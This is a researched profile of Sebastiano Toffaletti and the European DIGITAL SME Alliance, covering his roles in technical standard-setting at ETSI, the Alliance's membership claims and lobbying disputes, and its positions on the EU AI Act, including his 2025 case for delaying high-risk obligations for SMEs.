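# Sebastiano Toffaletti, Secretary General of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance

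## Who is Sebastiano Toffaletti, and what posts has he held?

Sebastiano Toffaletti is an Italian trade-association executive who represents small technology firms to EU institutions. Since 2008 he has headed the secretariat of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance ("the Alliance"), a Brussels association of national and regional groups of such firms, called PIN-SME until 2016. He has worked on technical standards for much of his career and has held elected office at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. In recent years he has also taken part in debates on the EU's AI law and Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

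The EU defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as an independent firm with fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Such firms make up 98% of European businesses, according to the EU brochure *Putting small business first*. Few of them can pay someone to follow a draft law or a standards committee for years, while large technology companies employ specialists to do it. In Comms Business' *New Technology Association Gives UK Technology SMEs an EU Voice*, Fred Noble, chairman of the British association UKita, complained that smaller organisations had historically had little say in EU laws that affected their business, and gave this as the reason for joining PIN-SME when it began. Small firms had also campaigned for years against software patents, which they believed strengthened monopolies, and they wanted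 a permanent voice in Brussels.

As Secretary General, Toffaletti runs the Alliance's permanent staff. The president is a separate officer, elected by the members for a fixed term. The Alliance's *Elected Representatives to Drive Europe's Digital Future* (2024) reports that the members re-elected Oliver Grün as president in 2024 for another two years. Grün is at least the third president. The first was Johann Steszgal, an Austrian, and Charles Huthwaite, a Briton, was president when Grün joined the board as a vice-president, an appointment that PresseBox carried in Germany. Toffaletti has been secretary general under all three. A secretary general speaks for policies that the members have, at least in principle, settled through their elected officers, so a statement by either Grün or Toffaletti is not automatically a statement by the other.

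### Education and the founding of PIN-SME

Toffaletti has a master's degree in management, economics and industrial engineering from the University of Bologna, according to CPDP's *Sebastiano Toffaletti*, a speaker biography from a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection. His published biographies name no employer before 2008. The one trace of an earlier post is in a launch report on a technology blog, TechTaxi's *Small computer firms sing same song for Europe* (2007), which introduced the new secretary general as "NORMAPME's Sebastiano Toffaletti" but did not give his job there or its dates. The European Commission and UEAPME, the European employers' organisation for crafts and SMEs, had set up NORMAPME in 1996 to bring small firms' concerns into standard-setting. Around 2014, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *ETSI elects PIN-SME representatives to Board and Vice Presidency* credited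 him with more than ten years' experience in standards and regulation for SMEs. That would mean he started this work in about 2004 or earlier, which is consistent with a period at NORMAPME but does not prove one.

Accounts of his part in the founding differ. Tech Europe's speaker page, *Sebastiano Toffaletti*, calls him "co-founder", while the American standards body ASTM calls him "founder" in the introduction to an interview, *European SMEs and Standards*. According to the launch report, UEAPME created PIN-SME, with national SME federations from eight EU countries as founding members. The statutes were signed in Brussels on 3 December 2007, and Steszgal became president and Toffaletti secretary general at the same time. A founding in 2007 is consistent with a start in 2008 because he was appointed four weeks before the new year.

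In about 2014, the association itself described his role more modestly, saying that he "contributed to constitute" PIN-SME. "Founding secretary general" would fit the record best. "Co-founder" is acceptable as a loose term for someone who helped set up the organisation, but it may mislead readers who know the word from start-ups, since the founding members here were federations. "Founder" alone leaves out both UEAPME and those federations.

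### Why standards matter to small firms

A technical standard is an agreed specification for a product or process, such as the signals between a telephone and a mast or the force a safety helmet must withstand. CEN (2022), one of the three standards bodies the EU recognises (ETSI is another), told manufacturers that standards are always voluntary and that they may use other technical specifications to prove that they comply with the law.

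In practice the choice is narrower, because following a "harmonised" European standard brings a legal advantage, which the European Commission's *Personal protective equipment (PPE)* describes. EU law sets essential health and safety requirements for products such as helmets, and a harmonised standard translates those requirements into specifications and tests. If a manufacturer follows the standard, the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. Otherwise the manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance directly, which can be slow and expensive.

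Toffaletti has also worked in this field as secretary general of SME Safety, an association of small manufacturers of safety products. He took the post in 2012 and sat on CEN and Commission groups dealing with protective equipment. SME Safety is still active; it helped to write Small Business Standards' *Compendium on Personal Protective Equipment to support construction SMEs*. It is unclear whether he still runs it, as the Alliance's biography of him does not mention the post.

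In the ASTM interview, given while he was on the ETSI Board, Toffaletti described standards as both a help and a barrier. They give small firms access to markets in other EU countries, but they can also favour one technology over another or require tests that only large producers can afford. To take an invented example, a firm that sells 1,000 helmets must recover €20 on each to cover a €20,000 test, while a firm that sells 200,000 must recover only ten cents. The people who write such a test into a standard therefore help decide which firms can stay in the market, and Toffaletti complained that small firms seldom take part. An SME's expert is typically its owner or chief engineer, who needs the time, the travel money and good enough English to attend, while larger companies send staff who work only on standards. He did not think it was enough for a standards body to declare its meetings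 open to all, because a few participants could still take over.

Several studies cited in *Luring European SMEs into ICT Standardization* support him on attendance. They suggest that large firms dominate almost all the working groups in which experts draft standards for information technology. Toffaletti also made a stronger accusation. He said that he had personally dealt with cases in which large companies used standards to distort competition, that very few had ended well, and that antitrust authorities lacked the legal grounds to intervene. He named no case in the interview, so the accusation rests on his word. Large firms' dominance of the working groups is consistent with it, but could equally result from money and patience alone.

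### Small Business Standards and the ETSI Board

The Alliance helped to found Small Business Standards (SBS) in 2013. SBS is the association that represents SMEs in standard-setting under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation. Toffaletti (2019) described its aims in *Iniziative e finanziamenti dell'UE per la partecipazione delle PMI nella normazione*, a talk for an ETSI roadshow of workshops on 5G, cybersecurity and connected devices for Italian small firms. They were to represent SMEs in the process, make them aware of the benefits and persuade them to take part. SBS also sends experts into the committees. According to Olabarria's *Women in ICT standards*, it had 71 of them in 2023, including 17 in information and communications technology. The legal basis may change, since the Commission told ETSI's members that it had scheduled a revision of the regulation for the end of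 2026.

SBS can also put forward candidates for office at ETSI, which is how Toffaletti reached the Board. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations and produces standards, including those for mobile telephone networks. According to ETSI's *Our structure*, the Board oversees the technical work programme, approves the terms of reference of technical groups, endorses the appointment of their chairs, approves resources for specialist task forces and advises on the budget. Board members vote on which groups exist and what they may work on, but do not draft standards in that role. These votes can matter a good deal to a small firm, because a group's remit often determines early on which problems its standard will address.

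ETSI's members elected Toffaletti to its Board for 2014–2017 and again for 2017–2020. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *ETSI appoints new Board until 2020* quotes him as hoping that standards made in Europe would be accepted worldwide. This fits his remark in the ASTM interview that small firms lose influence as standard-setting moves from the local to the global level. If he is right, the best outcome for the Alliance's members is a standard written in Europe, where they have a seat, and then adopted elsewhere.

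SBS nominated him again, and he won his third election on 1 December 2020 (Small Business Standards, *ETSI General Assembly*, 2020). He promised to champion "inclusiveness of SMEs and other under-represented stakeholders", and said that small firms should stop seeing standards as a boring and incomprehensible black box.

Toffaletti had one vote among many on ETSI's 2017–2020 Board. ETSI lists him as representing SBS, alongside members from Nokia, Intel, Huawei, Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and Qualcomm and officials from the British, Dutch and German governments. In the Board elected three years after his last election, ETSI (2023) counted three SME representatives among 27 members. Three members can raise an objection or look for allies, but they cannot block a decision on their own.

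He appears to have left the Board after those three terms. SBS nominated his colleague Justina Bieliauskaite, the Alliance's innovation director, for the 2023–2026 term, and ETSI's members elected her, according to the Alliance's *ETSI Board appointment for 2023-2026*. The CPDP biography, which lists him on the Board "since 2014", looks out of date on this point.

Toffaletti is one of two vice-chairs of ETSI's General Assembly, the meeting of all members, according to ETSI's list as of June 2026. The other is Magnus Madfors of Ericsson. Tech Europe's speaker page lists Toffaletti as "Vice Chair of ETSI", which is correct but imprecise, because the Board also has vice-chairs. They come from Orange, Nokia and the German economics ministry.

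Toffaletti was most likely appointed at the start of 2025. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *ETSI General Assembly* (2020) reports that the members gave the post to Massimo Vanetti, an SBS expert, in December 2020. They re-elected him two years later for a term that ran until 31 December 2024, according to the Alliance's *ETSI General Assembly* (2022). At the same meeting, they elected Madfors to the second vice-chair position. Madfors is still there, so Toffaletti must have followed Vanetti.

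People from the small-firm side had held the post before either of them. They included Peter Statev, whom SBS nominated together with Toffaletti the first time, and Vladimir Poulkov, the owner of a small Bulgarian engineering firm. The members gave Poulkov a second term, as SBS noted in *ETSI re-elects Vladimir Poulkov as Vice Chairman*.

ETSI's General Assembly ranks above its Board. It sets policy and strategy, agrees the budget, appoints the Board and the Director-General, and approves changes to the statutes. A vice-chair helps to preside and can stand in for the chair, but the members make the decisions. Toffaletti has moved from a post with a vote on technical management to one with more standing but less direct say over particular standards.

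### Seats outside ETSI

His remaining seats are mostly places to advise and meet people. The best documented is at the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), an association of companies, research bodies and public bodies. In about 2019 he chaired its working group on support to SMEs and coordination with countries and regions, according to Cyberwatching.eu's *Sebastiano Toffaletti*. The chair of such a group guides its agenda and common positions. He later became vice chair of ECSO itself, though neither Tech Europe nor the Alliance gives the date. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Sebastiano Toffaletti* lists the title as "Vice Chair (SME)", which suggests that he holds the post on behalf of ECSO's smaller members. The post gives him a role in leading an industry body, but no power over EU cybersecurity rules.

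The same biography is the only source for three more seats. One is on the board of the European Internet Forum, where he has served since 2020. The forum brings members of the European Parliament together with companies and associations to discuss digital policy, so a board member can help shape its programme and has regular contact with legislators.

The Alliance says he also sits on the "EU High-Level Forum on ICT standardisation", but no forum seems to have exactly that name. The Commission has a High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises it on priorities for new standards, and a separate Multi-Stakeholder Platform on ICT Standardisation, where older biographies place Toffaletti. Small Business Standards describes the platform as responsible for developing the Commission's Rolling Plan, which sets out where information technology standards could support EU policy. The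 Alliance has probably combined the two names and means the High-Level Forum. If so, he serves alongside Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, whose membership appears in the European Commission's *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*. She directs DIGITALEUROPE, a rival association whose members include the largest technology companies. Both can press the Commission to make a topic a priority, but it can decline.

Toffaletti's third seat is on the steering committee of D4SME, an OECD initiative on how small firms take up digital technology. The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy states. Committee members help choose what the initiative studies and discusses. Through this work, the OECD can publish findings and make non-binding policy recommendations to governments. The Alliance does not say when he joined the committee.

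## What is the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, and whom does it represent?

Toffaletti holds several of these seats on behalf of the Alliance, which grew out of a dispute over software patents. A software patent protects a method that a program carries out, so a developer can infringe one without copying any code. In the early 2000s the Commission proposed a directive on such patents. UEAPME opposed them, and Agence Europe's *According to UEAPME, software patents would be a blow* (2005) reports that in June 2005 it condemned the European Parliament's legal affairs committee for failing to rule them out unequivocally. Parliament rejected the directive the following month. In a statement reproduced in ESP Wiki's *Statements from UEAPME*, Hans-Werner Müller, UEAPME's secretary general, took the vote as clear proof that software must stay outside patent law. The vote was weaker proof than he claimed,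 because it left existing law unchanged.

Both sides in the dispute over software patents claimed to speak for small firms. EICTA, the industry association now called DIGITALEUROPE, brought small companies to Parliament to argue for the patents. The FFII, which campaigned against them, looked into these companies in *EICTA sends Microsoft to represent SMEs on software patents in EP* (2005). It reported that a Microsoft vice-president chaired the board of one, and that the chief executive of another had a second job managing a Microsoft product. The FFII conceded that other signatories had no ties to a big firm, though it thought them badly informed. It also complained that the tactic had convinced some members of Parliament that most SMEs wanted software patents.

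Two and a half years later, UEAPME set up the Alliance, then called PIN-SME. In the launch report published in TechTaxi, Müller traced the new body to these "past battles". UEAPME is now called SMEunited, and the Alliance is still a member.

### What the figure of 45,000 firms counts

Most firms belong to the Alliance indirectly, through a national or regional association that is a member. A software company in Aachen, for example, might join BITMi, the federation of Germany's mid-sized IT firms, which Grün has also led. BITMi is one of six full members listed in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Members & Partners*, so the company counts towards the Alliance's total without applying to the Alliance itself.

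CNA, another full member, is an Italian confederation of craft and small businesses in general. Older lists named only its branch for communications and advanced services as the member, while the current one names the confederation. The Alliance does not say which of CNA's firms it includes, so it is harder to say whom it represents in Italy. Skillnet Ireland, also a full member, is a national agency that promotes workforce training, and the firms it serves are probably closer to clients than to members. The remaining three full members are associations of IT companies in Bulgaria, Romania and Spain.

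The Alliance also has 15 associate members, including an IT cluster in Kharkiv and UNIZO, a Belgian organisation for the self-employed. Three associates are umbrella groups with members of their own. The Italian DIGITAL SME Alliance, for example, includes an association of lift installers and a blockchain company. Cluj IT of Romania and Assintel of Italy belong to the Alliance both directly and through an umbrella group, so their firms can easily be counted twice.

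The European DIGITAL SME Alliance says on its general description page that it has more than 45,000 companies and 30 associations. Its membership list has 21 direct members, or 35 organisations if those under the umbrella groups are included and duplicates removed. Neither total matches the 30 associations, a figure that may be out of date or counted differently.

The number of firms has also changed, and the Alliance does not explain why. At the launch, PIN-SME claimed more than 50,000 enterprises with around 200,000 workers, or about four per firm, according to Comms Business. By about 2020, the Alliance had 28 associations in 18 countries but only about 20,000 enterprises, according to Swapcard's events page *European Digital SME Alliance*. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's EU web page, *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, still gives about 20,000 firms, with the current figure of 30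 associations. Changes in membership may explain part of the difference. UKita and the Austrian body UBIT, whose representative was the first president, are missing from the current list of members.

The Alliance's *Become a Member* reports that the 45,000 firms have 600,000 employees and annual revenues of 5 billion, presumably in euros. That would be about €8,300 in revenue per employee, which would not cover most technology workers' wages, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. The 45,000 is best read as a rough estimate of how many firms the Alliance can reach through its members.

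The Alliance's membership total is a poor guide to how many firms shape or support a given position. In 2022, just over 50 small and medium-sized innovators signed its open letter on the AI Act, about one for every 900 firms the Alliance claims. Twenty-four technology firms, some of them larger companies, backed an earlier letter on competition in digital markets, according to the Alliance's *Join SME efforts for fair competition in the digital markets!*. Many more firms may have agreed without signing, but the membership total cannot show that they did.

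### Who decides and who speaks

The Alliance has an elected president and an administrative council, or board, which oversees the association between members' meetings. According to the Alliance's *BECOME A DIGITAL SME MEMBER*, only full members can view material about the board's activities on the association's website. An individual company can join the European Digital Innovators Club, a service the Alliance offers separately from association membership.

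Signumi's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, a summary of Belgian company data, lists eight administrators, including Grün and Toffaletti. Toffaletti therefore seems to sit on the governing body as well as run the staff who answer to it, which is common enough in trade associations. The entry does not show whether he has a vote, but it suggests that he has more say in policy than the title of Secretary General alone would imply.

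Working groups supply much of the Alliance's technical content. For instance, small-firm experts in its Focus Group AI commented on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the Alliance published their comments. The Alliance later opened a joint group with the EIT, the EU's innovation institute, and invited small technology firms and AI experts to join, according to its AI page.

A firm can influence an Alliance position through its national association or by sending someone to a working group. Working groups take time that a small company may not have. Toffaletti makes the same complaint about standards committees, and it probably applies to his own association too. Grün or Toffaletti may present the finished position, or the Alliance may publish it without a named author.

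### Staff, money and independence

The secretariat grew from the equivalent of 12.4 full-time staff in 2022 to 20.1 in 2024, according to Signumi's data. Over the same period, gross margin rose from about €779,000 to €1.39 million. In Belgian accounts, this is roughly operating income minus purchases of goods and services, before wages are deducted. The Alliance lost about €83,000 in 2024, but had just over €1 million in equity to absorb the loss.

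It had €2.76 million in cash and €2.28 million in debts at the end of that year. Associations that take part in EU projects often have cash and debts like these, because the EU pays part of a grant in advance and the recipient owes work or money in return, but there may be other explanations. Signumi gives neither turnover nor a breakdown of income, so it is unclear how much of the income comes from EU projects and how much from members' fees.

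However, EU projects are a substantial part of the Alliance's work. Its description page lists them first among its actions, ahead of conferences and position papers. Its AI projects include GenAISA, which develops training in generative AI, and EUSAiR, which helps design an EU-wide framework for regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing AI systems).

This income could make the Alliance hesitate to criticise the Commission, which runs many of the funding programmes, or lead it to favour policies that create more projects of the kind it can join. There is little sign that it hesitates to criticise the Commission. In October 2025 the Alliance called for a delay in enforcing the AI Act, before the Commission had proposed one, and Toffaletti has publicly called the Commission unprepared to deal with lobbying by large companies.

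The risk of favouring more projects is harder to dismiss. The Alliance asked legislators for sandboxes in the AI Act and then joined a project to help design them. It may have wanted to carry out an idea that its members supported, but it also had an organisational interest in the result. The Alliance does not appear to have answered this concern publicly, although it does advertise the projects.

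The Alliance has been clearer about money from large technology companies such as Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, describes it as a trade association that receives no Big Tech funding. The Alliance does campaign alongside some sizeable firms whose interests overlap with its own on app stores. Its website lists its membership of the Coalition for App Fairness, which Epic Games, Spotify and other companies founded to oppose the large stores' terms.

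### Other bodies that speak for small technology firms

DIGITALEUROPE also claims more than 45,000 companies, and similarly counts the firms in its national associations along with its direct corporate members. The two figures therefore do not show which association better represents small firms, and some companies may well be in both. The associations differ in who else belongs to them. A small firm in DIGITALEUROPE has to share a position with some of the companies it depends on or competes with. Corporate Europe Observatory names Alphabet, Google's parent company, as a DIGITALEUROPE member.

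SMEunited is closer to a parent organisation of the Alliance than a rival. Under its former name, UEAPME, it represented over 12 million enterprises across all trades, with nearly 55 million employees. That gives it far more influence than the Alliance on tax or labour law, but members such as bakers and builders have less reason to care about the terms on which a start-up rents an AI model.

The Alliance's sharpest quarrel has been with ACT, formerly the Association for Competitive Technology, which says it represents app developers. The quarrel began in 2009, when the Commission objected to Microsoft building Internet Explorer into Windows and ACT joined the case on Microsoft's side. The Register's *ACT backs Microsoft in Brussels' IE legal spat* (2009) described ACT as a trade group whose members included Oracle, eBay and Microsoft. ACT's submission included a declaration of concern from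 74 European SMEs, according to its *ACT submits response in EC browser case* (2009).

PIN-SME attacked the submission and accused ACT of wanting small firms to benefit from a Microsoft monopoly. ACT denied this, replying that many small developers wrote programs that relied on code inside Internet Explorer to fetch information from the web. It said these programs could stop working if the Commission forced Microsoft to remove or lock that code, and that a rival browser would not replace the code. ACT also pointed out that PIN-SME "automatically" counted the individual members of its associations, and said that no position could have the support of every small technology firm in Europe.

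ACT was right about this, whatever its motives. A company that builds on a dominant product can have different interests from one that competes with that product, even if both have ten employees. The Alliance's own members are divided in the same way, which the single figure of 45,000 doesn't show.

ACT's funding is a good reason to doubt that it mainly represents small developers. In 2023 it confirmed that half of its $13.5 million budget came from Apple, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. That year, Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) and the German group LobbyControl filed a complaint about ACT's entry in the EU Transparency Register, a public database where lobbyists declare their interests and funding. ip fray, a website critical of ACT, reports that ACT has long claimed 5,000 small members but lists fewer than 500 in the register, and that the small members pay no fees. The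 Alliance's links to its firms may be indirect, but the firms chose to join the associations that connect them to it.

### The front-group charge of 2022

In 2022 the Alliance accused Big Tech of using "shell organisations" that posed as representatives of start-ups and SMEs while promoting their funders' views. It made the accusation at the end of *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, an unsigned statement on the AI Act. The Alliance did not name any of the organisations, but cited as evidence a letter that three members of the European Parliament, Paul Tang, Christel Schaldemose and René Repasi, had sent to the Parliament's president that July.

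Techzine's *Big tech 'shadow lobbying' under fire in European Parliament* reported that the letter concerned two other laws: the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest ones. The Alliance applied the same charge to lobbying on the AI Act but gave no separate evidence for it.

In October the three members filed complaints with the Transparency Register. They accused Google, Amazon and Meta of lobbying through smaller organisations, and named three groups that claimed to represent small firms: Allied for Startups, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council (3C). They also named CCIA and IAB Europe, two trade associations whose members include all three companies. According to Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying*, CCIA and IAB Europe had approached legislators on behalf of a campaign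 called Targeting Startups, which was not in the register.

The accused groups answered in Lomas (2022), *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, a report for TechCrunch:

| Group or company | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Google | It had declared its partnership with 3C in the register. |
| Amazon | It worked with 3C only in the United States and had not asked it to lobby on EU law. |
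| 3C | The register had examined its entry and closed the case in June 2022. |
| Allied for Startups | More than 40 independent start-up associations vote on its priorities every year. |
| SME Connect | It had always been open about its advertising coalition, and large companies could take part as "Friends of SMEs". |
| CCIA | It had signed a few joint statements with Targeting Startups but never funded it. |
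| IAB Europe | It was "absurd" to suggest that it posed as anyone but its own members. |

Meta had not replied when the report appeared. These answers confirm some of the links but not the most serious allegation, that the companies told the groups what to say. They also show that a public link can be hard to find. A legislator who looked up Google could see its partnership with 3C, but 3C's own entry listed no members or affiliations.

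The register closed the 3C case, but this is only weak evidence in the group's favour. In February 2024 the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, found in its *Decision on how the Secretariat of the EU Transparency Register handled complaints* that the register's staff had not properly investigated hidden links in a case involving the food industry. They had accepted the organisations' explanations too readily and defined "affiliation" too narrowly. Allied for Startups later had to correct its entry after a complaint that it had understated its lobbying budget, according to LobbyControl (2025). The correction damages its claim to have complied fully with the rules, but does not prove that Big Tech sets its policy.

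Toffaletti made a similar accusation under his own name in 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory and two partner groups had studied who registered for the Commission's workshops on the Digital Markets Act, and found that one in five registrants had a link to the companies under scrutiny. He told the groups that Big Tech used "a wide range of shady practices" and that the EU institutions were unprepared to prevent them.

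The Alliance has since overstated that study. On its campaign page *Uncovering Big Tech Lobbying*, it claims that over 20% of participants "failed to disclose their industry affiliations". The study's one-in-five figure counted all participants with a link, whether or not they had disclosed it. SOMO, one of the partner groups, has published a correction saying that many of the registrants had disclosed their affiliations.

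## What have Toffaletti and the Alliance asked for in the EU AI Act?

The Alliance's 2022 statement accusing Big Tech of using front groups was mainly about who should meet the AI Act's obligations when a small firm builds its product on a large company's model. The Alliance's later statements on the Act mostly quote Grün. The argument Toffaletti signed himself, in October 2025, was about timing.

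The AI Act divides AI systems into four tiers. It prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Providers of chatbots and similar tools mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the remaining systems are largely unregulated. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German start-ups, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or because its purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, education and law enforcement. General-purpose AI models, on which other firms build products, come under separate rules based on their capabilities, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

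The provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that develops and sells it, has to manage its risks (Article 9), check the quality of the data (Article 10), write technical documentation (Article 11), make the system accurate and robust (Article 15) and run a quality management system (Article 17). It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Many providers can do this check themselves, but an outside body must assess some products.

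### Who should answer for a large model

Suppose a ten-person firm sells software that ranks job applicants. The software sends each CV to a large language model through an API (a connection to software on another company's servers) and turns the reply into a score. The Act lists hiring as a sensitive use, so the firm has to answer for a model it did not build and data it has never seen.

In 2022 the Alliance argued that such duties would be expensive, if not impossible, to meet. A firm that uses an API cannot inspect the training data, document the whole system or confirm that the model's developer managed risk and quality properly. The Alliance therefore wanted developers of the most advanced models to make those models conform to EU requirements "as much as possible" before selling them. A handful of companies would then do this work once, instead of hundreds of their customers each having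 to attempt it.

The argument is strongest on training data, which only the developer has. It is weaker on risk management, because the developer may not know whether a customer is using its model to rank job applicants or to write advertisements. An interviewee at the forklift maker Jungheinrich called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in a white paper by Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. The developer can supply facts about the model, but the small firm still has to assess its own product.

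Broadly, the Act leaves a small firm responsible as the provider of its high-risk system, although the Alliance wanted to shift that responsibility. The firm's supplier must, however, agree in writing to give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Under the wording of Article 25 that the European Union adopted in 2026, this applies even to developers who release general-purpose models under open-source licences. A company that supplies a complete AI system need not help a customer who turns it into a high-risk one, if it has clearly ruled out that use.

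A fairer division of duties was one of seven demands in the Alliance's *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, which 60 companies and business associations signed in autumn 2022. The others were:

- guidance and support for SMEs
- mandatory regulatory sandboxes designed with SMEs in mind
- a place for SMEs in standard-setting
- fines adapted to a provider's size
- an AI Board that supports innovation as well as compliance
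- investment in European digital infrastructure

The adopted Act includes measures similar to several of these requests. It requires member states to create sandboxes and gives SMEs priority access to them. It also provides for training, simpler documentation and lower fees.

### The threshold for the largest models

In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models, should regulate themselves. The Alliance accepted this only for start-ups and medium-sized companies. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published days before the final negotiations, it asked for a third-party conformity assessment of "very large" models, which it suggested defining by computing power and the numbers of end users and business users. Grün said that the law should regulate models only if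 they dominate the market.

Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023) reported that Amnesty International also opposed self-regulation, but Amnesty's concern was fundamental rights. An exemption for smaller developers fits the Alliance's commercial interest better than it fits that concern, because some Alliance members might want to build their own models, and a small company's model can also discriminate.

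The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The strictest rules for models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but do not need the outside conformity assessment that the Alliance wanted. Training compute became the only automatic threshold, although the Commission can consider user numbers when deciding whether to apply these rules to other models.

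Training compute is a poor measure of market dominance. A European developer with few customers could exceed the AI Act's compute threshold, and a smaller model that thousands of firms depend on could stay below it. The Alliance nevertheless welcomed the threshold in *AI Act*, its response to the deal, and said it probably covered only three companies, all American. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that by November 2025 the trade association CCIA was calling the threshold outdated and wanted it raised.

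### How many systems are high-risk

In December 2023 the Alliance also warned, citing unnamed "researchers", that up to 58% of AI systems could be high-risk under the original definition. The figure comes from *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI. It classified 106 systems from a public library of examples and found that 19 were high-risk (18%) and 42 were unclear (40%). The 58% figure assumes that every unclear case is high-risk.

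appliedAI itself reported that, in discussions with the EU institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to fall into the lower category. It expected cautious companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk anyway, so the higher figure does say something about how firms might behave. But the sample was small and covered each business function about equally, whatever its share of real AI use. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, so a different mix would have changed the total considerably. The Alliance's "up to" was accurate, but it should have added that the confirmed share was 18%.

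Better evidence now exists for the Act as adopted. The appliedAI Institute used a language model and human reviewers to assess the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI start-ups. Of the 559 start-ups it could classify, 142 (25.4%) had a high-risk product. Even if the other 69 all did too, the share would be about 34%.

The Commission had expected only 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the German study counts a start-up with one high-risk product and four harmless ones as high-risk. Still, the study gives some reason to think the Commission's estimate was too low for start-ups.

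The Commission has responded to complaints about the burden by saying that most AI systems are exempt from the main obligations. Virkkunen (2025), answering for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, added that many high-risk systems need only a self-assessment and that SMEs can get help from sandboxes and publicly funded centres. She may well be right about AI systems in general, but exemptions for most other companies' products make little difference to a start-up whose only product is a hiring tool.

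### What compliance might cost

Estimates of an AI provider's compliance costs vary widely. In *The AI Act*, a guest post on the Alliance's website, Pellegrino reported a model by Intellera, the consultancy where he is a partner. For a provider with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million, compliance would cost about €4 million, €301,200 or €229,444, depending on the method.

The highest figure assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to the AI's market value. The calculation divides that value into units and counts the cost of compliance for each one. This is unrealistic for most software, because a firm can document and test a product once and then sell it to many customers. The figure of €301,200 instead adds up software development costs and the compliance work related to research and development. It falls to €229,444 if public innovation hubs and testing facilities take on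 some of the work.

These sums are about 17%, 1.3% and 1% of the firm's revenue. The middle one seems the most reasonable starting point, since the lowest depends on help that may not be available everywhere. Intellera took its method for the €4 million estimate from a 2021 study for the Commission, but that study put the first-year cost of one product at €216,000–319,000 for a firm of 50 employees. If such a firm earned as much per employee as the one Intellera considered, this would be roughly 3–4% of its revenue. The burden is therefore heavier for smaller firms, as the Alliance says, but the evidence for costs in the millions is weak.

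The Commission originally estimated a maximum cost of €10,000 per company but conceded in 2025 that several of the costs could be higher, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

### Toffaletti's case for delay

Most high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 23 October 2025, Toffaletti (2025), in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, supported the Act's aims but argued that the EU was not ready to enforce it. He relied on three gaps:

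- **Standards:** CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, had published 15 of the 45 standards needed. The Commission had published none, and nearly half would still be missing in August 2026.
- **Sandboxes:** By May 2025 only Spain had one ready, and it was not fully tested. Denmark, France and Luxembourg planned to adapt existing schemes, while ten countries had not even proposed legislation.
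- **Authorities:** Only eight member states had clearly designated the market surveillance authorities that were supposed to supervise firms and advise them.

In his view, this left firms to guess what compliance meant and risk expensive rework, or to hold back their products. SMEs, unlike large developers, could not absorb the cost. He proposed that high-risk obligations should bind SMEs no earlier than six months after all relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were working, because SMEs would need that time to study the standards, test their systems and make changes.

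Official sources broadly support his account. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) acknowledged that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, but did not repeat his counts. The standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and a revised one in August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

If anything, Toffaletti was too hopeful about standards. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference is listed in the EU's Official Journal, so the 15 published standards did not yet give firms that protection. The first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after the obligations were originally due to start. The others were still in development.

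Six months is a relatively modest request. *Making digital regulation work*, an article about interviews with 23 AI providers, says a firm may need 6–12 months to implement a single standard. Telecommunications associations wanted a year after the standards were ready.

Toffaletti also complained that an EU project supporting sandboxes would deliver its final guidance only in July 2026. This was probably EUSAiR, which the Alliance had joined, though the op-ed does not mention the connection. In another co-signed letter, the Alliance complained that discussions of the Act's secondary legislation were moving too fast for smaller firms to contribute. Both complaints may be fair, but more time for consultation would probably have delayed the guidance further.

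### Objections to delay

The op-ed describes how early enforcement would burden firms but leaves out the harm a delay could do to the people their systems assess. High-risk systems include tools that screen CVs, mark exams and evaluate loan applications. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Armangau that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Agustín Reyna of the consumer organisation BEUC said that the Commission's wider package of digital changes would benefit Big Tech almost exclusively.

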